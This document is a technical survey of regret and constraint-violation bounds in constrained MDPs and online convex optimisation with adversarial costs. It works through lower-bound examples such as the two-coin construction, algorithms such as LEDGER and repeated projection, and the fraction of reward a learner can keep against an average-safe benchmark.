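Taking the positive part of the observed cost instead systematically overestimates the violation. Under the delivery robot's best safe policy, one run in ten costs 1, and no other run has a positive total. A learner that adds up the positive costs it observes would therefore record a violation of about 1,000 over 10,000 episodes, even though the policy never exceeds the limit.

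The algorithm of Sinha and Vaze needs dₖ·qₖ to set the penalty for violation and to decide whether dₖ enters the gradient. With bandit feedback, the learner can estimate dₖ without bias in the same way as the rewards, but it doesn't observe dₖ·qₖ, so it doesn't know whether to use the estimate.

### The two-coin example

Suppose each episode has one step and there is only one state. Action 0 has reward 0 and cost 0. Actions 1 and 2 each have reward 1 and a cost that is +1 or −1 with equal probability, drawn independently across episodes. Within each episode, the costs of actions 1 and 2 always have opposite signs in world A and are always equal in world B.

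| Toss | World A: costs of actions 1 and 2 | World A: even mix | World B: costs of actions 1 and 2 | World B: even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | +1, −1 | 0 | +1, +1 | +1 |
| Tails | −1, +1 | 0 | −1, −1 | −1 |

The even mix takes actions 1 and 2 with probability 1/2 each. In world A, its expected cost is 0 in every episode, so it is the every-episode benchmark, and it earns a reward of K. In world B, it is unsafe half the time.

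The learner sees only one coin per episode. Whichever of the two actions it takes, that coin shows +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of everything before. Comparing action 1 in one episode with action 2 in the next doesn't help, because the coins are tossed again each episode. The learner's observations therefore have the same distribution in both worlds, and so does its behaviour.

Let X be the expected number of times the learner takes action 1 or 2. In world A, it earns X instead of K. In world B, its expected cost is positive whenever the coins show +1, and this happens half of the time regardless of what the learner has planned. Hence

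regret in A = K − X, and strong violation in B = X/2.

Regret in world A plus twice the violation in world B is always K, so either the regret in A or the violation in B is at least K/3. For K = 1,000, a learner that never takes the risky actions has a regret of 1,000 in A, and one that always takes them has a violation of 500 in B. The best compromise is to take them 667 times, which gives a regret of 333 in A and a violation of about 333 in B.

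No amount of computation helps the learner, nor does knowing that one of these two worlds will occur. Longer episodes don't help either, because the adversary can set all rewards and costs after the first step to 0. Under full feedback, the learner would see both coins after the first episode and know which world it was in. The full cost vector that Zhu and colleagues reveal to their learner after each episode therefore does more than simplify the proof.

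A margin barely changes the result. Let action 0 have cost −ρ, so it has slack ρ in every episode of both worlds. The learner can now take the risky actions with a total probability of ρ/(1 + ρ) without exceeding the limit in world B. If it takes them with probability x, its expected cost when the coins show +1 is x − ρ(1 − x), and its expected violation is at least half of that. Adding regret and violation as before, but with the violation multiplied by 2/(1 + ρ), gives at least K/(1 + ρ), so the larger of the two is at least K/(3 + ρ). This lower bound is still K/4 with the largest possible margin, ρ = 1.

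Weak violation can be much smaller than strong violation. If the learner always takes a risky action in world B, its total cost is a sum of K fair coin tosses, typically of order √K. Over a million episodes, the weak violation is about 1,000, while the strong violation is about 500,000. For adversarial costs and bandit feedback, *Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* gives guarantees of weak violation of order √K and a fraction of the optimal reward.

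### Why the example doesn't affect stochastic costs

The coin tosses come from a fixed distribution, so these costs are stochastic as well. SV-OPS, the algorithm of Stradi and colleagues, achieves regret and strong violation of order √K under bandit feedback when costs are stochastic. The two results are consistent because, for stochastic costs, strong violation is defined with the mean cost function instead of dₖ. Every action in the example has mean cost 0 in both worlds, so a learner that always takes action 1 has no violation under that definition.

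*Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* also applies the positive part to the mean cost of the learner's mixed strategy, because even the optimal strategy would have linear strong violation if violation were measured from sampled costs and actions. In world A, for instance, the even mix draws an action with cost +1 in half of the episodes.

The adversary can also fix the costs in advance instead of tossing coins. If the average over all sequences of tosses is at least K/3, some particular sequence is at least that bad for the given learner, and the adversary can choose that one. The learner is then judged on the actual costs, since there is no distribution to average over. The corruption C of such a sequence is of order K, so the example is also consistent with *Taming Adversarial Constraints in CMDPs*, which bounds regret and strong violation under bandit feedback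 by Õ(√K + C).

The right measure depends on whether an unsafe day is acceptable when the average day is safe. Suppose a floor is slippery on a random half of days, and driving fast costs +1 on those days and −1 on the others. The mean measure always counts driving fast as safe, because its average cost is zero. The measure for adversarial costs, which a safety inspector would probably prefer, counts it as unsafe on every slippery day.

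For costs with a fixed mean, bandit feedback also adds little to the bounds in large state spaces. Yu and colleagues remark that their algorithm for linear CMDPs needs only a few modifications to handle stochastic costs with bandit feedback, since estimating the costs doesn't change the leading terms of the bounds. They leave bandit feedback on adversarial costs to future work. The two-coin example is a linear CMDP with one feature per action, so no extension to that setting can keep √K bounds on both regret and strong violation against the same benchmark.

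### When the learner sees a noisy value

*Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (Vaneet Aggarwal, September 2026) proves a closely related result for online convex optimisation, where there are no states. The learner picks a point and then receives noisy observations of the loss gradient, the constraint gradient and the constraint's value at that point. Bandit feedback in a CMDP is similar, because the total cost of one run is a noisy observation of the policy's expected cost.

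The proof again uses two situations that produce the same observations. The learner picks a number x between 0 and 1 and earns x. In the first situation, the cost is x − 1/2 in every round, and a coin toss adds an error of +θ or −θ to the cost the learner observes. In the second, the learner observes the cost without error, but the coin toss makes the cost itself either x − 1/2 + θ or x − 1/2 − θ. The gradient of the cost is 1 in both situations, so even exact gradients would not help the learner tell them apart.

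Write y = x − 1/2. In the first situation x = 1/2 is always safe, and the learner's regret against it is −y per round. In the second, its expected strong violation per round is half of [y − θ]⁺ + [y + θ]⁺. For every y,

−y + [y − θ]⁺ + [y + θ]⁺ = max{θ, |y|} ≥ θ.

Regret in the first situation plus twice the violation in the second is therefore at least θK, so either that regret or that violation is at least θK/3. If the noise can have standard deviation up to σ, θ can be as large as the smaller of σ and 1/2. With σ = 0.1 and K = 10,000, the bound θK/3 is about 333.

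This is the same weighted sum as in the two-coin example, and for the same reason. In world A the randomness comes from the learner's own draw between two actions whose costs cancel, while in world B it is part of the cost function. Aggarwal's result does not by itself settle CMDPs, because it allows any noise of bounded variance, whereas in a CMDP the noise comes only from the random path and the learner also knows which actions it took. The two-coin example shows that this extra knowledge isn't enough.

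### Knowing the noise helps only a little

The coin-toss proof works only if the noise differs between the two situations. Aggarwal therefore also considers Gaussian noise with a known standard deviation σ. The cost is now x − 1/2 + ζ, with a new random shift ζ in each round. A point is safe in every round only if it is safe for the largest possible shift, so the benchmark depends on that shift and not on the mean of ζ.

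Gaussian noise hides the top of a distribution very effectively. For any whole number ν, Aggarwal constructs two distributions of ζ that share their first 2ν − 1 moments but have different largest values, each of which occurs with probability at least 1/3. Once the noise has blurred them, a learner needs a very large number of rounds to tell the two apart. For fixed ν and large K, the larger of regret and strong violation is at least

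σK^(1 − 1/(4ν)) / (448ν²).

With ν = 25, this grows as K^0.99. Choosing the best ν for each K gives a bound of order min(σ, 1) · K(log log K / log K)². A sublinear guarantee therefore remains possible, but not one of order K^(1−δ) for any fixed δ > 0.

The constants in this second theorem are small. With σ = 1, the explicit bound is about 220 for a million rounds, below √K = 1,000, and about 15,000 for 100 million rounds, above √K = 10,000. The coin-toss bound for the same σ is K/6, or about 167,000 for a million rounds. As far as these two theorems show, known Gaussian noise could be much less harmful than noise of unknown form in runs of realistic length.

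### Budget violation and LEDGER

Aggarwal's positive result uses a measure between weak and strong violation. Budget violation is the largest total overspend over any interval of consecutive rounds:

budget violation = max{0, max over i ≤ j of the total cost in rounds i to j}.

Savings can offset overspending within the interval, but an early surplus can't offset a later overspend if the interval starts after the surplus. If the cost is −1 in the first half of a run and +1 in the second, the weak violation is 0 and the budget violation is K/2. If the costs alternate between −1 and +1, the budget violation is only 1, while the strong violation is K/2. For the robot that follows the reckless policy in every fifth episode, the budget violation is 0.4 no matter how long it runs.

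In practice, the budget violation is the size of the reserve needed to cover overspending. Suppose a battery starts full, covers any overspending, and recharges from savings up to its capacity. It never runs out if and only if its capacity is at least the budget violation.

Aggarwal's algorithm, LEDGER, keeps a balance Q of observed overspending, starting at 0. Each round runs as follows.

1. The learner sets the price of violation to w = α(exp(αQ) − 1), where α is of order √(log K / K).
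2. It plays its current point and sees the noisy gradients and the noisy constraint value.
3. It takes a step against the loss gradient plus w times the constraint gradient, and moves to the nearest allowed point.
4. It adds the observed value to Q, cut off at ±1/α, and subtracts a small amount. If Q is now negative, it resets Q to 0.

The balance adds up signed values, so the noise largely cancels. If it added only their positive parts, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ would increase it by about 0.4σ per round even when the true cost is 0, or about 4,000 over 10,000 rounds with σ = 1. The learner also sets the constraint's multiplier before it sees the new observations. If it set the multiplier afterwards, an error in the constraint value could be correlated with an error in the gradient, which would bias the product of the two.

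Resetting the balance prevents an early surplus from offsetting later constraint violations. The constraint's multiplier is 0 when the balance is 0, so the reset adds only a second-order error to the proof. The cut-off limits the effect of rare but extreme errors, which the exponential would otherwise magnify. The small subtraction compensates for learning errors, as in the algorithm of Yu and colleagues.

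Without needing a margin, LEDGER has expected regret of order √K against the best point that is safe in every round, and expected budget violation of order √(K log K). If D times the gradient bound is 1 and σ = 1, Aggarwal's explicit constants give an expected regret of at most about 4,400 over a million rounds and an expected budget violation of at most about 130,000, or 0.13 per round. Over 100 million rounds, the violation bound falls to 0.015 per round.

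The extra √(log K) is unavoidable. To see why, compare the costs ρ(x − 1) and ρx. Under the first, x = 1 is always safe, and under the second only x = 0 is. They differ by a constant ρ, which the learner must detect through the noise. Aggarwal shows that if a learner guarantees a budget violation of at most B, for B up to K/2, its worst-case regret is at least

(K/4) exp(−4B² / (σ²K)).

With σ = 1 and B = √K, this bound is about 0.0046K, so keeping the budget violation to order √K forces linear regret. A learner with regret of at most √K over a million rounds must incur a budget violation of at least about 1,175 in the worst case. The bound also holds for weak violation. In practice, the logarithm has little effect compared with the constants in LEDGER's upper bound.

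LEDGER doesn't apply directly to bandit feedback in a CMDP because its analysis assumes a fixed bound on the variance of the gradient estimates. When an estimate divides the observed cost by the probability of the action, its variance grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Unknown transitions would also bias the estimates.

### Can the result of Roy and Das be right?

Roy and Das (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) build on Sinha and Vaze's algorithm and need only one projection per episode. Rewards and costs are both adversarial, and the learner needs neither Slater's condition nor a known strictly safe policy. They state bounds of order √K, up to logarithms, for all four combinations of known or unknown transitions and full or bandit feedback.

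The full-feedback bounds are consistent with the other results and extend those of Zhu and colleagues, which required rewards to come from a fixed distribution. But if Roy and Das use the same feedback, benchmark and measure of violation as the two-coin example, then that example disproves their bandit bounds. The biased gradient estimators mentioned in their abstract don't change this, since any calculation based on identical observations gives identical results in both worlds.

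The bounds could still be correct in a different setting, most naturally one where the learner observes the policy's expected cost dₖ·qₖ exactly. In the two-coin example, the learner would then observe a cost of 0 for an even mix in world A and +1 or −1 in world B, so it could distinguish the two worlds after a single episode. It would also know whether to include dₖ in its gradient.

In online convex optimisation, from which Roy and Das take their method, bandit feedback usually means that the learner sees exact values. For example, in *Projection-Free Online Convex Optimization with Time-Varying Constraints* (2024), the learner sees the exact value of the constraint function at the point it played. It can therefore take the positive part itself, and it estimates the gradient by sampling nearby points. Even with exact values, moving from full to bandit feedback needs care. In *Projection-free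 Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, Sarkar, Chakrabartty and colleagues (2026) argue that bandit feedback requires a new form of surrogate loss and that earlier work overlooked this. According to Aggarwal, they too assume exact constraint values.

A weaker benchmark that may visit only state-action pairs whose own cost is at most 0 in every episode would also remove the conflict. The learner could then penalise the positive part of each pair's cost separately. This penalty, Σ q(s, a)[dₖ(s, a)]⁺, is linear in q, so the learner can estimate it from the pairs it visits. It is at least [dₖ·q]⁺, so keeping it low also keeps strong violation low. In the two-coin example, this benchmark would have to take action 0 in both worlds, and a learner that did the same would have no regret. The delivery robot's benchmark could never drive fast in the crowd and would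 earn 1.5 instead of 1.6.

The abstract does not specify which cost value the learner observes, which benchmark it is compared with, or how violation is calculated. Yu and colleagues list the result in a comparison table as a √K bound on strong violation for adversarial costs, but do not give the type of feedback. The result is compatible with the two-coin example if the learner sees exact expected costs or is compared with the weaker benchmark. On this evidence, it should not count as a √K guarantee for a learner that sees only the costs along its own path.

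Some applications can supply the missing number. If a company sends out 1,000 robots with the same policy on the same day, their average cost is close to the policy's expected cost for that day. Occasional inspections could also help. If the transitions are known and the learner sees the whole cost function in a random tenth of its episodes, which the adversary can't predict, it can calculate the positive part exactly in those episodes. Ten times the sum of these values is an unbiased estimate of its total strong violation.

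## Could the violation grow more slowly than the square root of the number of episodes?

The violation could grow more slowly than √K, where K is the number of episodes, if the learner knows the transitions and sees every cost function in full. In two dimensions, one algorithm keeps strong violation to order K^(1/3) with regret of order √K, and the best general lower bound on violation reported in March 2026 does not grow with K. A comparison of two nearly identical environments proves that slower growth is impossible if the learner must also learn the transitions and no policy satisfies the constraints with any slack. Regret of order √K is unavoidable in both cases.

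### Regret must grow as √K

The lower bound on regret holds even without constraints. Suppose all costs are 0, and in each episode a coin toss decides which of two actions earns 1 while the other earns 0. Over K episodes, the learner earns K/2 on average whatever it does, even if it sees both rewards after each episode. But one action usually wins more tosses by chance, so the better action in hindsight earns about K/2 + 0.4√K on average. The average regret is therefore about 0.4√K, or 40 over 10,000 episodes.

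Unknown transitions make the loss larger. For episodic MDPs with S states, A actions and a separate transition kernel for each step, Domingues and colleagues proved in 2021 that worst-case regret is at least of order √(H³SAK), even if rewards come from a fixed distribution. An MDP is a CMDP whose costs are all 0, so the bound applies here too. The leading term for OMDPD, the algorithm of Zhu and colleagues, is √(NH³SAK), only √N times larger.

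### A lower bound on violation that stops growing

In their 2024 paper on online convex optimisation, Sinha and Vaze also prove that regret and strong violation must both be of order √K, but only if the dimension n of the decision set is at least K.

An example shows why the dimension matters. The learner picks points in an n-dimensional box with sides of length 1/√n, so the box has diameter 1. In round k, a coin toss decides whether the k-th coordinate must be at its upper or its lower end, and the violation is the distance from that end. The learner is off by half a side on average, so the violation over n rounds is √n/2. If the loss equals the same distance, the regret is also √n/2, because the point that meets all n requirements has no loss. After n rounds, the learner knows all the requirements and can avoid any further violation. The total violation is therefore √K/2 when n = K, but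 for a fixed n it stays constant as K grows beyond n.

In *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret*, Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze (2026) combine the two kinds of bound by using half of the dimensions to force regret of order √K and the other half to force violation of order √n. They call this the best known simultaneous lower bound, and report that violation of order √K was widely believed to be necessary in two or more dimensions.

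In a CMDP with known transitions, the polytope of occupancy measures has dimension n of at most SH(A − 1), because a policy has A − 1 free probabilities for each of the S states at each of the H steps. With ten states, five actions and ten steps, n is at most 400.

The coin-toss idea also works in a CMDP. In each episode, the adversary picks a random half of the remaining safe actions in every state and makes them cost 1 from then on. The learner's expected cost is at least H/2 in each of the first log₂A episodes, after which one safe action remains in each state. With ten steps and eight actions, the expected total is at least 15, and this bound does not grow with the number of episodes.

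### Accepting more regret for less violation

In *Beyond Õ(√T) Constraint Violation for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, Sinha and Vaze (2025) let the learner choose a number β between 0 and 1. Up to logarithmic factors, regret is of order √(nK) + K^β and strong violation is of order nK^(1−β). With β = 3/4 and K = 1,000,000 rounds, K^β is about 32,000 and K^(1−β) is about 32. A designer who cares much more about collisions than about delivery times might accept this tradeoff.

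The analysis starts with a special case in which the learner mixes N fixed options, called experts. Regret is of order √(K ln N) + K^β, and violation is of order K^(1−β) ln N. A CMDP with known transitions has this form if the experts are the deterministic policies, since every occupancy measure is a mixture of those policies' occupancy measures. There are A^(SH) such policies, so ln N is only SH ln A, or about 161 in the example with ten states. The bounds therefore carry over, up to factors of H. But the algorithm handles each expert separately, and the example has 5¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁷⁰, experts, so it can't be run this way in practice.

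### Projecting onto everything learned so far

The surrogate-loss algorithm penalises violation but does not rule out policies known from past costs to be unsafe. *O(√T) Static Regret and Instance Dependent Constraint Violation* (Vaze and Sinha, 2025) proves that, because of this, the violation is still of order √K log K even in one dimension with the same loss and constraint in every round.

Their projection algorithm rules such policies out. In a CMDP with known transitions, it would work as follows after episode k.

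1. The learner adds the constraint dₖ·q ≤ 0 to those from earlier episodes. The occupancy measures that meet all of them form the set Sₖ.
2. It takes a gradient step of length at most D/√k towards higher reward in episode k.
3. It moves to the nearest point of Sₖ, which determines the next policy.

The benchmark is safe in every episode, so it lies in every Sₖ. The usual calculation for gradient descent therefore still gives regret of order √K.

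For the delivery robot with fixed costs, the surrogate-loss algorithm could build up a violation of about 105,000 over a million episodes. The projection algorithm can exceed the limit only in the first episode, so its total violation is at most 0.4.

This requires more computation. Vaze and Sinha list the work per round as one projection onto the decision set, but the algorithm projects onto Sₖ. In a CMDP, this means solving a quadratic program with up to k cost constraints after episode k.

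When costs change, the total violation depends on how far the projections move the learner. The policy for episode k met all earlier constraints. If pₖ is its distance from Sₖ, its violation is at most Gpₖ, where G bounds the length of the cost vectors. The total violation is therefore at most G times the sum of the distances pₖ, and it remains to determine how large that sum can become as the sets shrink.

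If the sets are boxes with parallel sides, the sum is bounded by a constant. Each projection shortens the box along each axis by at least the distance it moves the learner along that axis, and no side can shrink by more than its original length. Vaze and Sinha also prove a constant bound for spheres. For general sets, their bound depends on the sets' shapes, so Vaze and Sinha switch to the surrogate-loss algorithm if the violation grows too large. This keeps the violation within order √K log K.

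### Why sets in the plane run out of room

A slanted cut can exclude the learner's current point while barely shortening the set in any direction. Balasundaram and colleagues showed that in two dimensions such a cut must remove a substantial area.

Suppose the learner is at a point x of the old set, at distance p from the new one. Draw a line through the nearest point of the new set, perpendicular to the direction of the move. The new set lies entirely beyond this line. Let w be the length of the line inside the old set. The triangle with corner x and base w lies in the old set but outside the new one, so

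loss of area ≥ pw/2.

Cutting off the triangle also replaces two of its sides by the base, which leads to

loss of perimeter ≥ √(p² + w²/4) − w/2.

If w is small, the perimeter falls by almost p. If w is large, the perimeter falls by only about p²/w, but the area falls by pw/2. The numbers below are for a set of diameter 1 and p = 0.01.

| Base w | Minimum loss of perimeter | Minimum loss of area |
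|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |

In the middle row, which is close to the worst case, the perimeter loss and twice the area loss are both about p^(3/2). In general, for a set of diameter D, each projection reduces the perimeter plus 2/D times the area by at least p^(3/2)/√(2D). This combined quantity starts at no more than 3πD/2 and never becomes negative, so the sum of p^(3/2) over all projections is at most about 6.7D^(3/2).

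For a given sum of p^(3/2), the total distance is largest when all K moves have the same length. Each is then at most about 3.5D/K^(2/3), and the K moves add up to 3.5DK^(1/3). Balasundaram and colleagues round this up to

strong violation ≤ 4GDK^(1/3).

For a million rounds the bound is 400GD, compared with about 61,000GD for the surrogate-loss algorithm.

They conjectured that the violation is constant in two dimensions, because their proof ignores how each projection affects the next. In three or more dimensions, the analogous measures, such as volume and surface area, gave them bounds worse than √K.

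### Higher dimensions

Sarkar and Sinha's *A Geometric Approach to Constrained Online Learning*, also from 2026, gives a bound for every dimension using the theory of self-contracted curves. A curve is self-contracted if, for any three of its points in order, the second is at least as close to the third as the first is. *Ubiquitous algorithms in convex optimization generate self-contracted sequences* (2020) restates the main theorem, that such a curve has finite length if it stays in a bounded region of a finite-dimensional space.

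Repeated projections onto shrinking convex sets produce a path of this kind, because each set contains all later points and projecting onto a convex set never increases the distance to a point in it. If there are no rewards, the total violation is therefore at most a constant, as Vaze and Sinha had also shown. With gradient steps towards higher reward, the path is no longer of this kind, but the lengths of those steps add up to at most about 2D√K. Sarkar and Sinha's violation bound is also of order √K, without the logarithm in the surrogate-loss bound.

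The constant in this bound makes it useless for most CMDPs. *Nested Convex-Body Chasing for Online Optimization with Evolving Feasible Sets* (Sarkar and Chakrabartty, 2026) reports that the constant grows as n^(n/2), which is 100,000 for n = 10 and about 10⁵²⁰ for n = 400. The paper's algorithm replaces this factor with √(n log n), which is about 49 for n = 400, ignoring constants.

After each round, the learner computes a point that satisfies all constraints so far and plays it in the next round. The violation in that next round is at most G times the distance from this point to its replacement, so the total violation is at most G times the length of the learner's path. To keep the path short, the learner uses an existing method for following shrinking convex sets with little movement. It accepts the point this method proposes if the total loss stays low enough. Otherwise, it moves to the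 point that minimises the sum of past losses plus a quadratic term among those satisfying all constraints so far.

The learner can choose the weight of the quadratic term. A weight of order K^β, for β between 1/2 and 1, gives regret of order K^β and violation of order K^(1−β), apart from factors in n. Sinha and Vaze (2025) obtain the same trade-off, but with a separate calculation for every expert. The learner here avoids those calculations but still has to solve a constrained minimisation problem exactly in every round.

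None of these results gives violation below √K together with regret of order √K in three or more dimensions. For the projection algorithm, a July 2026 result shows how much room is left. Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze (2026), in *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constraint Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm*, construct a problem in which its violation is at least of order K^((n−1)/(2n)). (The abstract prints an O where the theorem has an Ω, the symbol for a lower bound.)

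In two dimensions, the adversary uses about √K circles, each slightly smaller than the last, with about K^(1/4) points on each. The learner starts at the first point. The adversary introduces a constraint that cuts off this point by a distance of order 1/√K, then uses the rewards to lead the learner to the next point and cuts that one off in the same way. The cuts are so shallow that they don't remove the other points on the same circle. There are about K^(3/4) cuts, so the violation adds up to order K^(1/4).

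The authors' conjecture of March is therefore false, since the violation of the projection algorithm in the plane isn't constant.

| Dimension n | Violation at least of order | Violation at most of order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | constant | constant |
| 2 | K^(1/4) | K^(1/3) |
| 3 | K^(1/3) | √K |
| 400 | K^0.499 | √K |

The construction needs only linear rewards and constraints and fits inside any decision set of dimension n, so it also applies to CMDPs with known transitions. The delivery robot has three free probabilities, one for each state, so n = 3. If the robot always had to take the hall, n would be 2 and the K^(1/3) bound would hold. For a CMDP of realistic size, the projection algorithm can't improve much on √K in the worst case. A different algorithm might, because the July result covers only the projection algorithm.

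### Unknown transitions bring back √K

In the known upper bounds, estimating the transitions adds an error of order √K to the violation. The following example shows that no algorithm can avoid an error of this order without some slack.

Suppose the corridor has reward 0 and cost 0. The hall has reward 1 and leads with probability p to a crowded lobby, where the cost is 1, and otherwise to an empty lobby, where the cost is −1. Rewards and costs are the same in every episode, and the learner knows everything except p from the start.

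| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability p of a crowd | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/(2√K) |
| Expected cost of the hall | 0 | 1/√K |
| Best safe policy | always hall | always corridor |

Let R be the learner's regret in world A, which is the expected number of times it takes the corridor there. The learner sees at most K arrivals from the hall, too few to tell the worlds apart reliably. By a standard bound (Pinsker's inequality), the probability of any event differs between the worlds by at most about 1/2. The learner therefore takes the hall at least about K − R − K/2 times in world B. Each time adds 1/√K to its violation, so

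violation in B ≥ √K/2 − R/√K.

For a million episodes, the chance of a crowd is 0.5 in world A and 0.5005 in world B. A learner with a regret of 10,000 in world A has a violation of at least about 490 in world B. Raising that regret to 250,000, a quarter of the maximum, only lowers this bound to about 250. A learner therefore cannot achieve the trade-off between K^β and K^(1−β) when the transitions are unknown and no policy has slack. The bound also holds for weak violation, because no policy in world B has a negative expected cost.

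The bound changes if there is slack. When the corridor has cost −ρ, a similar calculation gives a violation of at least about √K/4 − ρR − R/√K. The learner can then keep its violation well below √K, but only with a regret of order √K/ρ. Stradi and colleagues found the same tradeoff for stochastic costs, where the learner's uncertainty about the mean cost has the same effect as its uncertainty about p here.

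### When √K violation deserves to be called optimal

When the transitions are unknown and there is no slack, √K is the best possible rate for both regret and strong violation, up to logarithmic factors. This limit comes from the difficulty of learning the transitions, which would remain even if the adversary never changed the costs. The guarantee of Zhu and colleagues is therefore optimal in K, and the term "rate-optimal" in the title of the linear-CMDP paper by Yu, Wei and Lee is justified.

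The dependence on problem size is less clear. If the cost and reward of the lobby repeat over the remaining H − 1 steps, the lower bound in the example becomes about (H − 1)√K/2. With ten steps this is 4.5√K, while the upper bound for OMDPD with ten states and five actions is about 778√K, plus a constant. The example doesn't show how much of this difference is unavoidable.

For known transitions and full feedback, the word "optimal" is justified for regret but not for violation. *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* calls violation of order √K tight without mentioning that the proof needs at least as many dimensions as rounds. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* is more careful and defines "nearly optimal" as order √K up to logarithms. The title of Roy and Das's paper also describes violation as optimal, and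 their results include the case of known transitions. In that case, a CMDP with n = 400 meets the dimension condition in Sinha and Vaze's theorem only if the run has at most 400 episodes.

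## How much reward can be kept against a benchmark that is safe only on average?

A learner can keep a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the average benchmark's reward with sublinear violation if no policy costs more than 1 per episode and some policy has slack ρ in every episode. This guarantees about 9% of the reward when ρ is 0.1 and 50% when ρ is 1. *No-Regret is not enough! Bandits with General Constraints through Adaptive Regret Minimization* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Celli, 2024) proves that no algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in general for problems without states.

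### Mixing in a safe policy

Researchers state such guarantees as α-regret, which compares the learner with a fraction α of the benchmark's reward:

α-regret = α Σₖ rₖ·q\* − Σₖ rₖ·qₖ.

If α-regret is sublinear, the learner's average reward eventually reaches at least α times the benchmark's, but its total shortfall from the full benchmark can still grow linearly. With α = 0.5, for example, the learner may collect only half of the benchmark's reward, however long it runs.

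The fraction comes from a simple mixture. Let q\* be the average benchmark and q° the policy with margin ρ in every episode. The polytope of occupancy measures is convex, so αq\* + (1 − α)q° is also the occupancy measure of some policy. In any episode, q\* costs at most 1 and q° at most −ρ, so the mixture costs at most

α − (1 − α)ρ,

which is 0 for α = ρ/(1 + ρ). The mixture is therefore safe in every episode. Rewards are non-negative, so it earns at least α times as much as q\*. If an episode has H steps that can each cost 1, the same calculation gives α = ρ/(H + ρ).

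The calculation never uses the fact that q\* is safe on average. It works just as well for the best policy without any constraints.

The fraction is a worst case and is often pessimistic. For the delivery robot, with ρ = 0.2 and H = 2, it is 9%. But when the crowded lobby contains only luggage in every second episode, the average benchmark's cost never exceeds 0.1. A weight of 0.2/(0.1 + 0.2) = 2/3 on the benchmark is then low enough to satisfy the constraint. The safe policy (corridor, then fast) earns 1 alone, so the mixture earns about 1.47 per episode, or 86% of the benchmark's 1.7.

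A learner that knows q° and ρ can use this mixture. At the start of each episode, it chooses a standard method for unconstrained problems with probability α, and q° otherwise. Its expected cost is at most 0 in every episode, and its α-regret is of order √K, even with bandit feedback and unknown transitions. But the learner usually knows neither q° nor ρ. Bernasconi and colleagues point out that estimating ρ from the early episodes doesn't help, because the adversary can change the costs later.

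### What full feedback already provides

With full feedback, the learner doesn't need to know q° or ρ. Any algorithm with √K regret against the every-episode benchmark also has √K α-regret against the average benchmark. The mixture is safe in every episode, so the every-episode benchmark earns at least as much as the mixture does. Hence

α Σₖ rₖ·q\* ≤ reward of the mixture ≤ reward of the every-episode benchmark ≤ reward of the learner + regret.

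The learner's α-regret is therefore never larger than its ordinary regret against the every-episode benchmark. The algorithm doesn't have to change, and its bound on strong violation still holds. When rewards are stochastic, OMDPD keeps the fraction α of the reward with strong violation of order √K, up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm of Yu, Wei and Lee does the same for adversarial rewards in linear CMDPs.

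The chain of inequalities also limits the gap between the two benchmarks. In the earlier example, where one benchmark earns K and the other earns 0, no policy has any slack. If the second action cost −0.1 instead of 0, the every-episode benchmark could take the rewarding action with probability 0.1/1.1 and earn about 9% of K.

### Why no algorithm can guarantee more

A small change to the two-world example shows how much reward a learner can keep at best. The safe action now costs −ρ instead of 0. The risky action still earns 1 and costs 1 in the first half. In the second half, it still earns nothing and costs −1 in world I and +1 in world II. In world I, the average benchmark again earns K/2 and the learner earns m, the expected number of times it takes the risky action in the first half.

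If the learner takes the risky action with probability x, its expected cost in that episode is x − ρ(1 − x) = (1 + ρ)x − ρ. Summed over the first half, its strong violation V is at least (1 + ρ)m − ρK/2. Rearranging gives

m/(K/2) ≤ ρ/(1 + ρ) + 2V/((1 + ρ)K).

The last term vanishes if V is sublinear, so the learner keeps at most ρ/(1 + ρ) of the benchmark's reward. This calculation uses only the first half of world I, so it would apply even to a learner that knew all the costs in advance. The benchmark has a strong violation of K/2, so no learner with sublinear strong violation can imitate it.

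For weak violation, safe episodes in the second half can offset earlier costs. In world II, always taking the safe action in the second half reduces the learner's violation by at most ρK/2. Its weak violation is therefore at least (1 + ρ)m − ρK, which caps the fraction at 2ρ/(1 + ρ). This cap does arise because the learner isn't told which world it is in. If it were told that it was in world I, it could take the risky action throughout and keep all the reward.

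| Margin ρ | Cap with sublinear strong violation | Cap with sublinear weak violation, if the margin stays at ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 67% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% |

A learner can't count on the last column, because the margin may shrink. Bernasconi and colleagues use almost the same two worlds, but in the second half of world II their safe action costs only −δρ, for some δ between 0 and 1. The learner can then recover no more than δρK/2, and the cap becomes (1 + δ)ρ/(1 + ρ). Since δ can be as small as the adversary likes, the cap for weak violation also comes down to ρ/(1 + ρ). World I, where the reward counts, keeps its margin of ρ. (The inequality in their printed theorem points the wrong way, but the sentence before it states the result correctly.)

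These arguments leave open whether a learner that can rely on a constant margin could keep more than ρ/(1 + ρ) with weak violation.

When the benchmark is the best policy without constraints, one world is enough to prove a cap. If the risky action always earns 1 and costs 1, a learner with sublinear weak violation can take it in at most a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of episodes, no matter what it knows. For episodes of H steps, repeating the same costs at every step changes the cap to ρ/(H + ρ), which matches what the mixture achieves.

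### One algorithm for stochastic and adversarial costs

An algorithm built for the every-episode benchmark can give up most of the reward when costs are stochastic. Suppose one action earns 1 and costs +1 or −1 on a coin toss, and the other earns 0 and costs −0.1. The first action's mean cost is 0, so the benchmark policy for stochastic costs always takes it and earns K. But the action exceeds the limit in half of the episodes, so an algorithm that keeps the positive part of every episode's cost small can take it only about 9% of the time.

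"Best-of-both-worlds" algorithms aim for the full benchmark if costs are stochastic and for the fraction α if they are adversarial, without the learner knowing in advance which kind it faces. Castiglioni, Celli and colleagues gave the first such algorithm for general constraints in 2022, for problems without states. With adversarial costs, it needs a known lower bound on ρ.

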